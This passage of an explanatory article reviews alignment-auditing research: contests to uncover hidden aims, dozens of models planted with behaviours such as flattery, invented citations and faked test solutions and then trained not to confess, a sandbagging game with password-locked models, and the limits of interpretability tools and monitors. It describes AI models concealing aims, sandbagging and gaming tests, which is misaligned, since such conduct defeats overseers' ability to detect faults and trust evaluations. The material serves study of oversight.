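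The auditors could also search the training data, which contained text about the errors that the model exploited. Another method was to make the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. The model had learned not to reveal its aim when writing as the assistant, so text it wrote in another role might reveal more.

The contest shows that an audit can succeed, but not how much the sparse autoencoder contributed. The successful teams had both the weights and the data, and the fastest result came largely from one person, who may simply have been very good at auditing.

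### Replaying the audit with AI agents

Human auditors can't repeat the contest, because they know the answer afterwards. Recruiting enough experts for a statistically meaningful result is also nearly impossible. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* addresses both problems by having AI agents repeat the same audit many times, starting from scratch each time.

Each agent could talk to the model, search its training data by meaning and use interpretability tools. A single agent found the aim in 13% of attempts, and often failed because it fixed on an early guess. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. They report that interpretability tools and the data search were both key to finding the aim.

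Credit for finding this aim therefore seems to be shared, though nobody has measured precisely how it should be divided. The researchers also developed their agents on the same model they tested them on, so the agents may succeed less often on other models. Training data is most useful to an auditor when it describes the problem. The researchers had added the text about scoring errors themselves, and if an aim arose by accident, the training data might contain no such documents.

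### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

Sheshadri and colleagues used more models for a broader comparison. They chose 14 behaviours, such as inventing citations, flattering users and subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. They planted each one using either documents that described the behaviour or conversations that demonstrated it. They then trained the models not to confess. In the milder version, the models imitated answers that revealed nothing, and the stricter version also penalised confessions. This gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

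An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. Whichever tools it had, it could hold ordinary conversations with the model, and it could make ten guesses at the end. The table gives some of the results.

| Additional tool | Behaviour found |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A helper AI writes many passages for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| A helper AI makes the model write users' messages | 53.2% |
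| A helper AI supplies the opening words of the model's replies | 51.6% |
| Changing the model's activations to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools need no access to the model's activations. Tools that used activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had the milder training against confessing. On models with the stricter training, the same tools made the agent perform slightly worse on average. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit for any group of models.

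In one of the exceptions, the model criticised proposed laws on AI. The agent noticed this in only one of 16 attempts, but it succeeded in eight with a sparse autoencoder, which showed latents for AI governance and regulation. Two of the tools without access to the model's internals raised the number to 15.

Part of the problem was that the investigating agent missed clues. One model faked solutions to programming problems by writing in the answers the tests expected. The sparse autoencoder found latents for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking generic questions about coding. The attempt to make models more honest also misled the agent, because the models often admitted to faults they didn't have. A more capable agent might make better use of the same clues.

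*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) gives another reason why methods that read activations can do worse. When an auditor asks directly about a secret, the model can refuse without using the secret, which leaves nothing in its activations for these methods to find. Supplying the first words of the model's reply makes it harder for the model to refuse. On direct questions, this worked better than reading activations, though reading activations still worked better than ordinary questioning.

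All these behaviours came from short, narrow training, which may leave unusually clear traces. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that aims that emerge more diffusely could be harder to find.

### A contest that the auditors lost

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested whether auditors could detect sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test of ability. Sandbagging could lead a developer to release a dangerous model with too few safeguards. A red team at the UK AI Security Institute prepared five models. Two did badly on some tests unless the prompt contained a password, and the other three did not sandbag. A blue team had to identify which models were sandbagging.

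The red team trained the sandbagging models to imitate a weaker model's answers so that their mistakes looked natural. It also gave models distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives.

1. In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, vary the prompts and use linear probes for deception. It accused all three honest models and missed one sandbagger, so it classified only one model of the five correctly.
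2. In the second phase, it had another 80 person-hours and could train the models further. A single correct example from a test was enough to restore the sandbaggers' full performance. This exposed the one that the team had missed, but some honest models improved too. The team ended with two correct classifications out of five, when tossing a coin would give 2.5 on average.

Here, probes did better than methods that used only the models' answers. They correctly flagged one sandbagger's deception on many tests, but they also flagged the double negatives, so the team didn't know when to trust them. In AuditBench, methods without access to the model's internals had done best. Which method works better seems to depend on the kind of concealment, which an auditor doesn't know in advance.

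The contest's more encouraging result for developers is that they don't need to know whether a model is sandbagging if they can train it on a few correct answers and then measure its ability. However, this training may work better on models that respond to a password than on models that underperform deliberately for their own reasons. Taylor and colleagues add that one blue team and ten models, including those from a practice round, are too few for any statistical guarantee.

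### Comparing the tools with the transcript

Researchers plant behaviours in models so that they know what an audit should find, but planted behaviours may not resemble natural ones. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Would This Change Your Answer?* by studying odd behaviour that models already showed.

1. They collected 30 responses to each prompt, and an AI model looked for anything unexpected.
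2. An AI agent changed the prompt in various ways and measured how each change affected the behaviour. In one case a model made a coding error, apparently because the names of two parameters were misleading, so the agent tried renaming them.
3. Another AI model, usually Claude Opus 4.8, read the original transcript and predicted whether a given change would make a difference. In some runs it could also use one of three tools that read the activations, including a sparse autoencoder.

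None of the tools improved the predictions, although each had helped in earlier audits of models with planted behaviours. For example, the tools usually described both the misleading names and the error, which were already visible in the transcript, but almost never indicated that one caused the other.

This result is important because three of the four researchers work at Anthropic, which regularly uses such tools in its system cards. A card might report that a model viewed bypassing a permission as legitimate. That is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed the permission when it viewed doing so as illegitimate, and reading the activations doesn't establish this. Karvonen and colleagues recommend treating such causal claims as "suggestive evidence" unless an experiment confirms them.

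They also explain that their test may understate how useful the tools are, because most of the behaviours were simple and anyone could find them by changing the prompt and running the model again. Auditors need interpretability most when they can't check a behaviour this way, for instance when they want to know whether a model suspects it is being tested. But there is less reason to rely on the tools in those cases if they add nothing in cases that researchers can check.

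### How reliable could detection become?

In 2025, Amodei wrote that Anthropic aimed by 2027 to have interpretability that "can reliably detect most model problems." He also said he would bet strongly that within five to ten years interpretability would work like an MRI scan for AI, likely to find a wide range of faults even in very advanced models. He worried that AI would advance faster than interpretability.

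The 2026 results suggest that the 2027 aim is unlikely to be met. Anthropic now uses interpretability routinely when it assesses new models, which is progress. But its researchers found no benefit from three leading tools on the one test with measured answers, and in AuditBench most behaviours went undetected even with tools that read activations. These results are only weak evidence about the longer bet, which runs until some point between 2030 and 2035.

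Nanda used to hope that researchers could understand everything important in a model. He told 80,000 Hours that this hasn't worked out, and that he no longer expects interpretability to guarantee that a model isn't deceptive. That would require understanding so much of the model that the rest was too small to contain any deception. He doesn't think any other method will give a guarantee either, and compares it to guaranteeing that a particular person will never betray you. He recommends combining several imperfect checks, including tests, probes that need little compute to run while the model is in use, and monitoring of its written reasoning.

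How much it helps to combine checks depends on whether they fail independently. Suppose three checks each miss 30% of deceptive models. If their failures are independent, only 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7% of deceptive models get past all three. If they all fail on the same models, 30% get past, the same as with one check. A model that recognises a test might both behave well and write harmless reasoning, so behavioural tests and reviews of its reasoning could easily fail together. A probe that reads the model's activations might still detect something, which is a good reason to include such methods even when they are weaker on their own.

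Yudkowsky and Soares are more pessimistic. On the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they guess that interpretability is between 1/50 and 1/5,000 as far along as it needs to be to handle the big problems in AI. They do admire some of the work, such as the research lab Transluce's study of why a small Llama model said 9.11 was bigger than 9.9. Some of the most active places in the network usually responded to dates, the September 11 attacks or Bible verses, where 9.11 does come after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed the activity in those places, the model answered correctly. Yudkowsky applauded the demonstration but pointed out that fixing such an error in a five-line program would have been trivial.

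Yudkowsky and Soares think the research is worthwhile and support much more funding for the field. They disagree with Amodei and Nanda mostly about how much an overseer needs to detect. A tool that detected 90% of serious faults would meet Amodei's aim of finding most problems, and Nanda would consider it a great help. Yudkowsky and Soares would care more about the other 10%, because they expect a single failure with a superhuman AI to be fatal. They also argue that even a perfect reading of an AI's thoughts would not show how to change its aims.

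### Estimating failures that no test has produced

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is trying to estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure from a model's weights, without waiting for one to occur in tests. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* explains the approach.

A made-up example shows why understanding how a model works could be better than testing it. Suppose a tiny model adds two independent inputs, each from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and fails if the total is above 8. The total has variance 2, so its standard deviation is about 1.41, and 8 is about 5.66 standard deviations above the mean. The probability of failure is therefore about 1 in 130 million. Ten thousand tests would almost certainly find no failures, and the rule of three would then give an upper limit of 3 in 10,000 on the probability of failure. The calculation is far more precise and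 requires no tests.

ARC has a method that does something similar for simple layered networks with random weights. It starts with the distribution of the inputs, works out the main statistics of the first layer's activations, then uses those to work out the next layer's, and so on to the output. This estimates the average output more efficiently than running the network on many random inputs.

Trained networks are a much harder problem, because training gives the weights structure that a calculation designed for random weights would miss. ARC hopes to record this structure as it forms. Examining only the finished network may not be enough, since most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that reading its code teaches you nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. In the post, ARC admits that it doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of finding and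 using such structure. Real inputs are also far more complicated than a normal distribution, and someone would still have to define a catastrophe mathematically.

If the method worked, it would address both weaknesses of behavioural tests, because it could estimate very rare failures and a model couldn't pass by recognising a test. It is currently a research programme, and auditors can't use it.

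### What EU law asks overseers to understand

The law requires much less than this. Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those employers use to select job applicants. Providers must design these systems so that overseers can properly understand the systems' relevant capacities and limitations and notice anomalies and unexpected performance. Overseers must also be able to interpret the output correctly, remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, and disregard it or stop the system.

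Article 14 requires as much understanding of a system as is appropriate and proportionate in the circumstances. It doesn't require anyone to explain what a network's weights compute, so good documentation and test results could meet much of the requirement. But an overseer who understands a system's limitations should also know what its tests could have missed.

These duties don't apply yet. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate.
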